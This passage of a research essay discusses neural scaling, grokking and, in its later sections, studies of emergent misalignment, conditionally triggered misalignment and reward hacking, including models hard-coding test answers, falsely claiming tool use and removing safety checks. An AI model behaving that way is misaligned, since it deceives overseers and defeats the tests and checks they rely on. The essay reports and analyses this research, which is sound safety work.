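In the simplest version of the model, each missed case adds the same amount to the loss, so the avoidable part of the average loss is proportional to the share of cases the network misses. As the network learns more quanta, the loss falls smoothly, even though it learns each quantum all at once.

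The same formula applies to a patchwork with one heuristic for each of the 100 most common situations. If the frequency of the kth most common situation is proportional to 1/k², ζ(2) is about 1.645, and the patchwork misses about 0.01/1.645, or 0.6%, of cases. If the frequency is proportional to k^(−1.5), ζ(1.5) is about 2.612, and the patchwork misses about 0.2/2.612, or 8%. It would need about 16,000 heuristics to reduce that to 0.6%.

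In the second example, the most common missed situation comes up only once in about 2,650 cases, but there are so many missed situations that together they come up once in 13. These exponents are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often training includes situations in which a model's motives matter.

For text prediction, there is at least a rough estimate. Michaud and colleagues measured how loss fell with size across six Pythia models, and in the quantization model their result implies an exponent of 1.083. They also grouped 10,000 of the smallest model's successful predictions according to which parameters were involved. Some groups corresponded to recognisable skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The sizes of the groups suggested an exponent of about 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The table applies the formula to all four exponents:

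| Exponent s | Missed with 100 heuristics | Missed with 1,000 | Missed with 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6% | 0.06% | 0.006% |
| 1.5 | 8% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| 1.24 | 29% | 17% | 10% |
| 1.083 | 65% | 54% | 44% |

With the lowest exponent, even 10,000 heuristics would miss almost half of all cases. To miss only 10%, a network would need about 600 billion quanta, many times the number of parameters in any Pythia model. The formula should not be taken literally that far down the list, but it shows how much the answer depends on the exponent.

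The evidence for the quantization model is mixed. The model worked well on an artificial set of 500 tasks. Each example consisted of 100 random bits and a marker showing which task it belonged to. Each task depended on three particular bits, and the network had to determine whether they contained an odd or even number of 1s. Networks learned most tasks suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. However, the researchers had picked the three bits for each task at random, so no general method could have worked them out from the other tasks, and a loss-seeker would also have had to learn every task separately.

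On most words, the Pythia models' predictions improved at several model sizes, which suggests that each prediction draws on several skills. Common heuristics may then partly cover a rare case, just as neurons that each respond to one property of a subtraction problem partly cover an unfamiliar one. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns comes in discrete pieces. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds that their model usually treats skills as independent, although some build on others. If rare skills are mostly combinations of common ones, a patchwork can cover rare cases with fewer heuristics.

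Other theories also predict smooth improvement with size or data, so such improvement does not confirm the model either. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicted how quickly loss falls as data increases, without assuming discrete skills. It used only two properties of text: how quickly the relationship between two words weakens as they get farther apart, and how much easier the next word becomes to predict with more context.

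Rare cases may also have more influence on training than their frequency suggests. In the Pythia models, predictions with almost no loss were by far the most common but contributed little to the average loss, much of which came from words with losses of 5–10 bits. Most of the remaining training pressure on a patchwork of heuristics therefore comes from what it still gets wrong, although some of that loss is unavoidable because nobody could predict the word.

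Carlsmith suggests more data and longer training as ways to reduce slack. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which uses the quantization model, assumes that repeated passes over the same text create no new rare skills. If that is right, only more data would extend a patchwork to situations missing from the text. In the quantization model, a network needs a minimum number of examples of a skill to learn it. With an exponent of 1.5, 100 times as much data would supply enough examples of about 22 times as many skills, and the missed share would fall from 8% to 1.6%.

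The cases a patchwork misses favour a signal-seeker only if the signal-seeker would do better in them. In text prediction, much of the tail probably consists of obscure facts, such as the birthplace of a minor politician, and wanting low loss doesn't give a model those facts. A signal-seeker has a better chance in reinforcement learning, where the instructions for an unfamiliar task may reveal how it will be scored. If a patchwork misses 8% of cases and loses one point on each, a signal-seeker that avoids the loss in a tenth of them has an average advantage of 0.008 points per case, rising to about 0.07 if it avoids the loss in nine tenths.

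## Small networks that switch from stored answers to one procedure

The arithmetic neurons in Llama and GPT-J were hard to classify as a patchwork or a procedure. Researchers avoid this difficulty by training small networks on artificial tasks with two known solutions. A network can store a separate answer to each task or learn one method that works for all of them. The researchers calculate what each solution would predict, then vary the number of tasks and check which predictions the network's outputs match.

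### Regression problems from a fixed pool

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression problems. Each problem has a hidden list of eight weights. The network receives a point, made up of eight numbers, and predicts a target. The target is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by its hidden weight, plus random noise. The network then receives the true target and the next point, up to 16 points per problem. It has to infer the weights from these examples while its own parameters stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning.

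Before training, the team drew a pool of weight lists at random, and every training problem used a list from this pool. The weight lists repeated, but the points and noise were new each time, so no sequence appeared twice.

If a network will only ever meet problems from the pool, the best solution is to store every list and compare each one with the examples so far. A stored list w then counts in proportion to

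exp(−[sum of squared errors of w] / 2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise, and the prediction uses the weighted average of the stored lists. For problems with newly drawn weights, the best solution is ridge regression, which ignores the pool. It calculates the weights directly from the examples and pulls them slightly towards zero to allow for noise.

As a simplified case, suppose each problem has a single weight, the pool contains only the weights 1 and 3, and σ² is 0.25, as in the experiment. After one example with a point of 1 and a target of 3, the stored-answer solution estimates the weight at 2.999, while ridge regression estimates 2.4. Suppose instead that the true weight is 2.2, which isn't in the pool, and the network sees ten examples, each with a point of 1 and a target of 2.2. Ridge regression estimates 2.15. The stored-answer solution estimates 3, because 3 fits the examples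 a little better than 1 does, and more examples of the same kind would not correct it.

The stored-answer solution is an unusually pure patchwork. Each stored list is a response, and the comparison with the examples is its gate.

With up to about 64 problems in the pool, the trained network matched the stored-answer solution, doing as well as possible on problems from the pool and badly on new ones. With larger pools, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. To locate the change, Raventós and colleagues gave the network more training sequences without adding problems to the pool. For pools of up to 16,384 problems, the extra training brought the network closer to the stored-answer solution, as expected. With 32,768 or more, it brought the network closer to ridge regression instead. The team calls the point where this effect reverses the task-diversity threshold. For a network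 with half as many layers and half the width, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 problems.

Above the threshold, the network solved new problems almost as well as possible, but its training loss was higher than the stored-answer solution's would have been. An inability to store so many lists precisely does not alone explain this behaviour. The team compared the network with a blurred version of the stored-answer solution, in which each list stood for a region around it. Even with the amount of blurring that worked best on new problems, this version did worse on them than the network.

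The threshold rose fairly slowly as the problems became more complicated. It roughly doubled each time the number of weights doubled, from about 16,000 problems at eight weights to 33,000 at 16 and 66,000 at 32, although the range of possible problems grows exponentially with the number of weights. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but made performance somewhat worse. Making the small network deeper or wider raised the threshold, while widening the larger network made no difference.

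### Why memorising becomes expensive

Some networks switch from stored answers to a general method during training, without any change in the data. Power and colleagues reported this in 2021 and called it grokking. The network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, then suddenly learns to solve new ones after much more training.

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) studied grokking mainly in addition with remainders. The network adds two numbers between 0 and 112 and gives the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. It trains on some of the 12,769 possible problems. In one randomly chosen run, the network got every training problem right by step 200. Its loss on the other problems began to fall only around step 3,500, and it solved them well by step 6,000.

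On their account, the network contains two circuits, or internal mechanisms for producing answers. One stores the training answers. The other adds by turning dials, much like the helix in larger language models. Even when every training answer is right, the network can lower its loss by becoming more confident, which usually requires larger parameters. Weight decay pushes the parameters back down. Training therefore minimises

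prediction loss + λ × ½ × (sum of squared parameters),

where λ is the strength of the weight decay. A circuit is efficient if it gives confident answers with small parameters. When both circuits get every training problem right, gradient descent can still lower the total by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other.

The delay arises because the general circuit is efficient but slow to learn. Varma and colleagues built a simple simulation from two ready-made tables of answers, a general one and one that was right only on the training problems. Training adjusted how much each table contributed. Performance on unseen problems jumped late when the general table was both more efficient and slower to learn. It improved from the start when both tables were learned equally fast, and it never improved when the general table was less efficient.

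A memorising circuit has to grow with nearly every new training example, whereas the general circuit already gives the right answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each stored answer adds 0.1 to the sum of squared parameters, and that the general circuit adds 100 however many examples there are. Storing answers gives the smaller sum below 1,000 examples, and the general circuit does above that. Varma and colleagues call this crossover the critical dataset size. The earlier bit-count example has the same kind of crossover, measured in bits instead of squared parameters.

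To measure how large the parameters had to be for memorising and for the dial method, the team trained some networks on random answers, which they could only memorise. They trained others on so much data that the dial method accounted for more than 95% of the output. To reach a given level of confidence, the memorising networks needed larger parameters as the dataset grew, while the general networks did not. However, the required size varied considerably with the random starting point, and some memorising networks needed smaller parameters than the general ones.

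These measurements partly resolve Vendrov's doubt about whether weight decay favours short programs. In this task, the method with the short description also needs smaller parameters once there are enough examples. The measurements don't show that short descriptions and small parameters go together in general.

### Two predicted reversals

If the account is right, a network should lose its general method when its dataset shrinks. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 problems, then continued training them on small subsets. The networks saw no new problems and no contradictory answers. When the subset was below a certain size, the networks still solved the problems in it, but their accuracy on the rest fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The team calls this ungrokking and also observed it in other arithmetic tasks and in permutation tasks.

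It happened at almost the same size for different strengths of weight decay, as the team had predicted. Stronger weight decay penalizes both circuits more, so it does not change which one has the smaller penalty.

The second, less definite prediction was that a network trained close to the critical size might end up with a mixture of the circuits and solve only some of the unseen problems, because the circuits are about equally efficient there. The team trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 problems each, and at least six clearly ended up in this state, which they call semi-grokking. Many others passed through it. One network trained on 1,532 problems stayed at about 55% accuracy for 10 million passes through its data before reaching 100%.

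The critical size also depended on the network's history. A new network reached about 70% accuracy on unseen problems with around 2,000 training problems, while networks that had already learned the general method still had about 70% accuracy after further training on only 800–1,000. Varma and colleagues therefore call the idea of a single critical size oversimplified. A network can apparently keep at least part of a general method when further trained on too little data to learn it from scratch. The same could be true of a patchwork or a goal that a model acquires early.

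The account relies on weight decay, but grokking also happens without it, usually more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has some other tendency with a similar effect. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) found that a network kept its general method when researchers removed weight decay after grokking, and concluded that weight decay compresses the method but does not drive generalisation. But the network had already learned the method by then, so the result is weak evidence about what helped the network learn it. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reported results consistent with weight decay being a main cause of the switch.

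A network can also need both circuits permanently. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) examined networks trained on arithmetic data that included some wrong answers. It associates the strongest frequency in the networks' outputs with the general rule and the remaining frequencies with memorised answers. Such a network uses one procedure for most cases and stored exceptions for the rest, so whether a network is unified or a patchwork is a matter of degree.

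### A formula for fit and complexity

In the remainder task, both solutions give perfect training answers, so their difference in complexity can determine which one the network uses. In the regression task, the network may use ridge regression even though the stored-answer solution has a lower training loss. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formula that covers such cases by weighing each solution's fit to the data against its complexity.

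They tested it on regression and two other kinds of task, with pools of 4 to 4,096 tasks. In the first of the other two, the network saw a series of coloured balls drawn from an urn and had to predict the next colour. It could do this by working out which of its training urns the balls came from, or by counting the colours so far. In the second, it had to label an item, either by remembering the label from training or by copying the label of a similar item it had just seen.

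The formula gives the log-odds that the network uses stored answers:

η = γ × N^(1−α) × (L_G − L_M) − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β).

The first term represents fit. N is the number of training steps, and L_G and L_M are the average training losses of the general method and the stored-answer solution. The second term represents complexity. K_M and K_G are the description lengths, in bits, of the stored-answer solution and the general method. The other three numbers are fitted to the network's behaviour. α determines how quickly further training loses its influence, β determines how heavily complexity counts, and γ determines the overall weight of fit. The stored-answer solution's share of the prediction is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), and the general method supplies the rest.

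Early in training, N is small and complexity dominates, so the network behaves like the simpler, general method. As N grows, the better fit of the stored answers can eventually outweigh their complexity. Suppose, using invented numbers, that α is 0.5, γ is 1, stored answers lower the loss by 0.1, and the complexity term is 20. The two terms are equal when the square root of N is 200, so the network switches to stored answers at 40,000 steps. A larger pool takes more bits to store and brings the two solutions' losses closer together. If the complexity term doubles to 40 and the difference in loss halves to 0.05, the switch comes at 640,000 steps, 16 times as late.

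Nobody can compute the shortest possible description of a solution, so Wurgaft and colleagues used four standard programs to compress each solution's code, along with any data it had to store, and took the smallest result.

They compared the formula with networks in 72 configurations, each covering 11 pool sizes, and fitted α, β and γ on 80% of the combinations of pool size and training length. It predicted the networks' outputs closely:

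| Task | Measure of agreement | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | Share of variance explained | 0.97 |
| Balls and urns | Rank correlation | 0.97 |
| Labelling | Agreement | 0.92 |

The formula also predicted which solution a network resembled more, with correlations of 0.98 or 0.99 in the three kinds of task. The fit worsened when the team left out any of the three fitted numbers.

This is good evidence for a trade-off between fit and complexity, but weaker evidence that compressed code measures the kind of complexity that affects what a network learns. The fitted β rescales the measure for each configuration, and in three labelling configurations the team also had to multiply the size of the general method's code by five to get a good fit. The formula doesn't cover the earliest part of training, when networks resemble neither solution, and the team tested the formula's predictions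 only on tasks from the training pool.

Wider networks had lower values of β, so complexity mattered less and the networks memorised more. If this trend continues at larger scales, a large model could maintain a patchwork of heuristics that would be too complex for a small one.

### Whether the general method lasts

Raventós and colleagues argued that above the threshold, more training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. They trained their smaller network for up to 2 million steps and saw no reversal. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this. In their own regression experiments, networks with large pools moved closer to both solutions, but faster toward the stored-answer one. According to the formula, such a network will eventually switch to stored answers if these fit the training data better, although the switch may take too long for anyone to observe.

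Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence for two thresholds. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of symbols from a fixed set of Markov chains, each of which sets the probability of one symbol following another. The general circuit finds earlier appearances of the current symbol and uses what followed them to predict the next one. The memorising circuit summarises the whole sequence, identifies the chain and retrieves its stored probabilities.

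Below the first threshold, the network memorises before the general circuit can form. Between the two thresholds, it generalises for a while and then starts to memorise. Above the second, it keeps the general method indefinitely, apparently because it can't reliably store and retrieve so many chains. The temporary period of generalising became about four times as long each time the distance to the second threshold halved. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derived a similar temporary period in a mathematical model of documents with different topics, and that period also lengthened with diversity.

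Gibson and colleagues attribute the first threshold to a race between the circuits and the second to limited capacity. Diversity can therefore favour a general method for two reasons, but only the race would produce one in a network with ample room for stored answers. Such a network might then lose the general method with enough training.

### From a general method to a general goal

These experiments count against the claim that a patchwork is always more compact to represent. A list of stored answers was more compact than the general method when there were few tasks, but less compact when there were many. The experiments also support Wentworth's argument that varied training leads networks to use a few general routines.

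But a network can use a general method without having a goal. A network that uses ridge regression need not represent its loss any more than one that stores answers does. Above the threshold in the regression experiment, compression produced a general method that had a higher training loss than the stored answers. A network with the goal of low training loss, knowledge of the pool and room to store it would have used the stored answers instead.

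Applying the results to motives means comparing a set of separate drives with a general disposition to work out what the grader rewards. The disposition might do better than ridge regression did, because a competent signal-seeker should score at least as well as the drives. If the drives score equally well, as the first claim for patchworks holds, the case resembles the remainder task, where the resources each solution needs matter most. If the drives score slightly better because they are quicker or more reliable, it resembles the regression task, where longer training can favour the separate solutions.

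The tasks in these experiments also share an exact structure. The same equation solves every regression problem, and the examples always contain the information it needs. Michaud and colleagues' artificial tasks had no such shared structure, and reinforcement-learning tasks probably fall in between. Reinforcement-learning tasks all have a grader, but a model can apply a general method of scoring well only where the task, or information the model has about its training, indicates what the grader rewards.

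Real tasks also allow many solutions between a list of answers and a single procedure. Varma and colleagues say that the sudden jump in grokking depends on the absence of such intermediate circuits, and they expect language models to have many circuits that differ in efficiency and in how quickly training produces them. The Llama neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180 is an intermediate case, since it helps with thousands of subtraction problems. As tasks are added, a patchwork of such broad rules grows much more slowly than a list of answers, so the tasks would have to be more diverse before a general method became more efficient. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that their trade-off may also explain a 2024 experiment by Qin and colleagues, in which language models learned either a collection of heuristics or the underlying grammar, depending on the diversity and complexity of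 their data.

The thresholds measured in these small networks can't be applied to frontier models, which have far more capacity for separate drives than the small networks had for stored answers.

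## Fine-tuning a model to misbehave in one domain only

Every heuristic in a patchwork needs a gate that limits it to certain situations, and researchers have measured what it takes for a language model to learn one. They fine-tuned a model, training it further on a small dataset of bad medical advice. A model can fit this data in two ways. It can give bad advice on medical questions and behave normally otherwise, which requires a gate, or it can misbehave on every question, which does not.

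### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model to misbehave in one domain often makes it misbehave in others too. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer 6,000 programming requests with insecure code. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect now called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced it with bad advice in eight other areas, including law, health and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When a user needed money quickly, a model fine-tuned on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

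Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) note in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that a survey of experts had failed to predict the effect. (This is Edward Turner, not the Alex Turner of shard theory.) They wanted to know why a model learns the broad behaviour when the narrow one would fit its data.

### Training a narrow version

In 2025, researchers fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family on about 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. Afterward, about 60% of the model's answers to medical questions gave bad advice, and about 40% of its answers to general questions were misaligned.

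To train the model to give bad advice only on medical questions, the team mixed in good advice from other domains. The model still became generally misaligned even when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. With smaller shares, it learned neither the narrow nor the general behaviour well. Eliminating general misalignment took about 12 good examples for each bad one, and at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

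The team then penalised changes outside medicine directly. GPT-4o rewrote each medical example as a similar one in another domain, such as finance, with a good and a bad answer. During training, the penalty compared the probabilities that the original model and the fine-tuned model gave to the words of these answers. It used KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If P is the original model's probability for each possible next word x and Q is the fine-tuned model's, one standard form is

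KL = Σ P(x) × ln[P(x) / Q(x)].

Suppose the original model gives one word a probability of 0.9, leaving 0.1 for everything else. If fine-tuning changes these to 0.85 and 0.15, the divergence is about 0.01. If it changes them to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37. Identical probabilities give zero. Training minimised

loss on the bad medical advice + λ × KL on the other domains,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a weaker penalty, some models also appeared to have no general misalignment, but it emerged when the team scaled up the fine-tuned parameters. Those models had learned the general behaviour at a strength too low to show.

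### Comparing the two versions

The team made a narrow and a general version of three additions to the model, all at layer 24 of 48. The simplest was a steering vector, a list of 5,120 numbers that the network adds to its activations. The list is the same for every input, so the narrow version can work only if later layers respond to it differently when the question is medical. The other two were low-rank adapters, one of rank 1 and a larger one of rank 32, which leave the original parameters alone and add the product of two small trained matrices.

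The team first multiplied each addition by a range of factors and measured the loss on the medical data at each resulting parameter norm. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared parameters, so it measures the size of an addition. The narrow versions typically needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the general version's. The general version therefore fitted the data better and was more efficient, in much the sense that Varma and colleagues used for memorising and general circuits.

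Next, the team tested robustness by replacing part of each addition with random noise:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) × x + ε × y,

where x is the trained addition, y is noise at right angles to it, and ε is the amount of noise. At ε = 0.6, for instance, the result contains 80% of the original addition and 60% of the noise, and if x and y have the same norm, so does the result. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow version than for the general one. By this measure, the general version lay in a flatter region, the kind that one critic of the compression argument thought training favours.

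For the last comparison, the team took models that had learned the narrow behaviour, removed the KL penalty and continued training them on bad medical advice. Both the steering vectors and the adapters reverted to general misalignment. Adding the penalty to a generally misaligned model eventually narrowed its misalignment, but this is less surprising because the penalty directly penalises the general behaviour.

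Reversion matters because the comparison of losses is not quite even. The narrow versions were trained with an added penalty, which may have held back their medical answers too. The general version's KL divergence from the original model was about twice the narrow version's, on medical questions as well as general ones. Once the penalty was removed, a narrow model could have improved its fit by giving bad medical advice more confidently while still behaving well on other topics, but instead it began to misbehave on those topics too.

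Soligo and colleagues also found that the general version had more influence on predictions of pretraining-like text. In slides from November 2025, they said that their measures lacked a strong theoretical basis, that they had not tested whether the measures could predict how a model would generalise, and that they had run no pretraining experiments. The measures describe why training favoured one solution in this case, and a different dataset might favour another.

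### Why a gate might be costly

One commenter understood why general malice might be simpler than a conditional rule, but was surprised that it fitted medical data better. A member of the team suggested that the narrow model sometimes misjudges when to apply its rule. When it wrongly fails to apply the rule, it gives the bad answer in the data a very low probability, and the loss is very large because it is the negative logarithm of that probability.

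Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generally misaligned model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. A gated model gives it 0.6 when the gate opens, for a loss of 0.51, but only 0.001 when the gate misfires, for a loss of 6.91. If the gate misfires on 5% of medical questions, the gated model's average loss is

0.95 × 0.51 + 0.05 × 6.91 ≈ 0.83,

so it does worse on average despite doing better on 95% of the questions. It breaks even at a misfire rate of just under 3%.

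The commenter replied that language models are very good at recognising medical questions, and that a gate could also open whenever the model was unsure whether a question was medical. This would avoid most of the misfires without making the model malicious on unrelated topics such as dinner guests. The commenter thought the simpler policy's advantage might instead come from how quickly each policy improves. A complicated policy takes longer to get past its bad early versions, so a simple one may already fit the data well by the time the complicated one has a working gate.

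The explanation also depends on the logarithm. In reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for the bad answer and 0 for any other, the general model in the example would average 0.5 and the gated one 0.57, so training would favor the gated model. Yet Wang and colleagues found emergent misalignment in reinforcement learning too. They trained versions of OpenAI's o3-mini with graders that rewarded inaccurate answers, and models trained in several domains became broadly misaligned, so large losses from misfires can't be the whole explanation.

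Another objection concerns the training data, since GPT-4o wrote the bad advice under a short instruction to make it subtly misaligned while keeping the misalignment narrow and plausible. A second commenter argued that a model can absorb the equivalent of a two-sentence instruction more easily than a conditional policy, which would take a slightly longer instruction to describe. In this view, a change of personality is easy to learn because it applies to every input, whereas a conditional policy requires the model to learn how the output depends on the input.

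When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on errors written by people, such as wrong answers to maths problems and vulnerable code from public repositories, they saw hardly any misalignment in models that remained coherent. So whether the data is artificial may matter a great deal. But misalignment still spread in their reinforcement-learning experiments, where the model wrote its own answers and received only a score for each, so it had no text by a misaligned author to imitate.

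"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" attributes the spread of misbehavior beyond the fine-tuned domain to what a model learned in pretraining. The paper uses a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's activations into more interpretable features, to identify a feature that was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Such a character is more likely to give bad advice, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the persona, which also makes the other things the character would say more likely.

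If that is right, fine-tuning can select a trait that pretraining has already built, much as reinforcement learning could give a new goal to an existing planner. Pretraining also builds a concept of medicine, so the narrow version may be harder to learn mainly because fine-tuning has to connect the trait to that concept. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) provides some support for the role of pretraining. It used artificial tasks, each with an aligned and a misaligned variant. For the hardest task, the ratio of misbehaviour in other domains to misbehaviour on the task itself rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as the researchers put more of the misaligned variant into pretraining.

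### When the data give the gate something to do

In the basic experiment, every training question was medical, so a gate limiting the misbehavior to medical questions could never improve the score. The ungated solution made no errors for training to correct, like the agent that ran right when the coin was always at the right-hand end. When a patchwork is trained on varied tasks, however, opening the wrong gate lowers its score.

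Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested the effect of adding examples of good behaviour from outside the bad domain. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad answers in four domains, with and without an extra 5% of harmless examples. They chose examples on which deliberately misaligned models had a much higher loss than an aligned one, then left out refusals. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, with each figure taken from a single run.

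| Bad data | General questions, nothing added | General questions, 5% added | Same domain, nothing added | Same domain, 5% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.3% | 51.6% | 52.8% |
| Law | 25.3% | 0.8% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Medicine | 19.8% | 1.5% | 51.7% | 52.4% |
| Security | 26.3% | 1.3% | 16.8% | 18.2% |

Mixing in a few hundred well-chosen harmless examples made the misbehaviour mostly narrow, with almost no loss of the narrow behaviour. Even randomly chosen examples reduced general misalignment after medical training to 4.4%, while the rate of bad medical answers stayed at 52%. Mixing failed in Soligo's experiments, which is hard to reconcile with these results, although the two teams used different models and harmless data. A KL penalty did less well. Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the bad examples instead of to other domains, and the rate of bad medical answers fell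 to 36%.

However, a model that rarely gives misaligned answers to general questions may still have learned more than the trained behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. With a mixture of insecure code and ordinary conversation, misalignment stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. Asking for the answer in a Python template raised the rate to 25% with that mixture, and to 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code.

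These models had learned to misbehave only in certain contexts, but in those contexts they still misbehaved in many ways. A prompt about a fishing trip led to kinds of misbehaviour that had never appeared in the recipes. A heuristic can apply in few situations and still produce a wide range of behaviour, and the harmless examples had restricted only the situations.

The gates also responded more to the wording of an instruction than to its meaning. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without an instruction, most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler. With the original instruction they nearly always did, and some often did even when told never to adopt an unexpected character.

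### How general the general version is

Even when the fine-tuning data contains no harmless examples, the broad misbehaviour is stronger in some situations than in others. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. The fine-tuned models' answers tended to be less malicious on prompts farther from that data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When the researchers instead told the original models to be evil, the average correlation was close to zero. Fine-tuning therefore produces something between a trait that is always active and one that is active only in certain situations, and its influence weakens as situations become less familiar. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues,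 2026) also describes the effect as broad but uneven.

The trait may also differ from one dataset to another. Soligo's team had found that models fine-tuned on different bad data developed nearly the same internal direction for misalignment, with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are unrelated). Li and colleagues found similarities of about 0.8 between datasets in an advice or chat format, but −0.04 between medical advice and insecure code in the model Olmo. When they removed the medical model's own direction from it, its misalignment fell from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised the medical model's misalignment to 15.3%. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, cut emergent misalignment by about half on average.

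Other surface properties matter too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples appeared to undo misalignment almost immediately, but mainly because the good and bad answers differed in length.

### From a broad trait to a signal-seeking goal

The general version beat the narrow one because a single behaviour, giving bad answers, fit all the training data. Ordinary training rewards different behaviour in different situations, so a trait that always produced the same kind of answer would do badly. A signal-seeking model avoids that problem, but only by working out what scores well. The medical experiment measured the added difficulty of restricting a behaviour to one domain, but not the difficulty of working out what scores well, so it supports only half of the argument for a signal-seeking goal.

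The commenter who compared personalities with conditional policies pointed out that the two can overlap. A model with the personality of someone who games their training might cheat on hard problems and behave well on easy ones. If pretraining has built a representation of such a character, training could select it, as it seems to select a malicious one, and the model would then be close to a signal-seeker.

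### Whether reward hacks stay in coding

Reward hacking, or getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading, provides a more direct test. A coding model can make a program pass its tests by hard-coding the expected answers. If it does this because it seeks reward, it should also exploit flawed grading outside coding, whereas a heuristic triggered only by programming tests should not make it do so.

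Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that rewarded cheating. They then gave it new programming problems whose tests contradicted the task, so the model could pass only by cheating. On one set, its rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38%. The rate rose only slightly on another set, built from repairs to real software, and on text tasks with a stated grading rule that could be exploited, such as a thank-you note scored by how often it used phrases like "grateful". The model already cheated often on the text tasks before this training, which left less room for an increase. But the small rise on software repairs suggests that the training increased cheating mainly in a domain even narrower than coding.

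*Countdown-Code* (2026) found that models that learned to cheat in its training environment also cheated on two other sets of programming problems, though less often on the harder set. The cheating therefore spread somewhat, but both new sets were still within programming.

Other kinds of misbehaviour spread further. Wang and colleagues studied a model from the o3-mini family that had learned to cheat on about 80% of its programming tasks. It gave no misaligned answers on their main test, but it was more likely than a model trained under a stricter grader to claim it had answered questions that required tools it didn't have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of an objective. Both behaviours could be signs of a drive to look successful, or of a general dishonesty unrelated to reward.

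Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to hack rewards in its production reinforcement learning became emergently misaligned, with effects beyond coding. According to Dubiński and colleagues, further training on human feedback left one model misaligned only in certain contexts, as harmless data had done in their own experiments. They also report that Anthropic substantially reduced the effect with inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the behaviour is acceptable, for example that it may hack the tests.

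That reduction suggests that much of what spread was not reward-seeking. A successful hack earns the same reward whether or not the instructions permit it, so training should strengthen a reward-seeking goal either way. Permission changes what the hack implies about the model's character. The permission may have to be part of the task to have this effect, though. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) first trained a Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then on 103 programming problems that it could hack. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment.

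## A frontier model's growing attention to its grader

A language model may not need to discover reward during reinforcement learning, because it has already read about reward in pretraining. A participant in the 2022 exchange made this argument about Turner's imagined agent, whose developer presses a reward button whenever something makes them smile. The participant argued that the agent doesn't need trial and error to learn that pressing the button brings more reward than doing what the developer wants, since even GPT-3 could explain that. The agent only has to notice that its situation resembles ones it has read about, act on that once and receive the reward.

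Turner replied that this knowledge is part of the agent's world model, not a motive in its policy. He knows about the reward circuits in his own brain but doesn't primarily care about activating them.

The answer to Turner described how the fact could become a motive. A pretrained model may recognise its task as the "make humans smile" task that people have written about, and so give some probability to an action aimed at the button. If it takes that action, the reward strengthens whatever produced the action. A pretrained model can therefore reach reward by imitating something it has read, without needing an accident like the one in which shard theory's baby first touches a lollipop.

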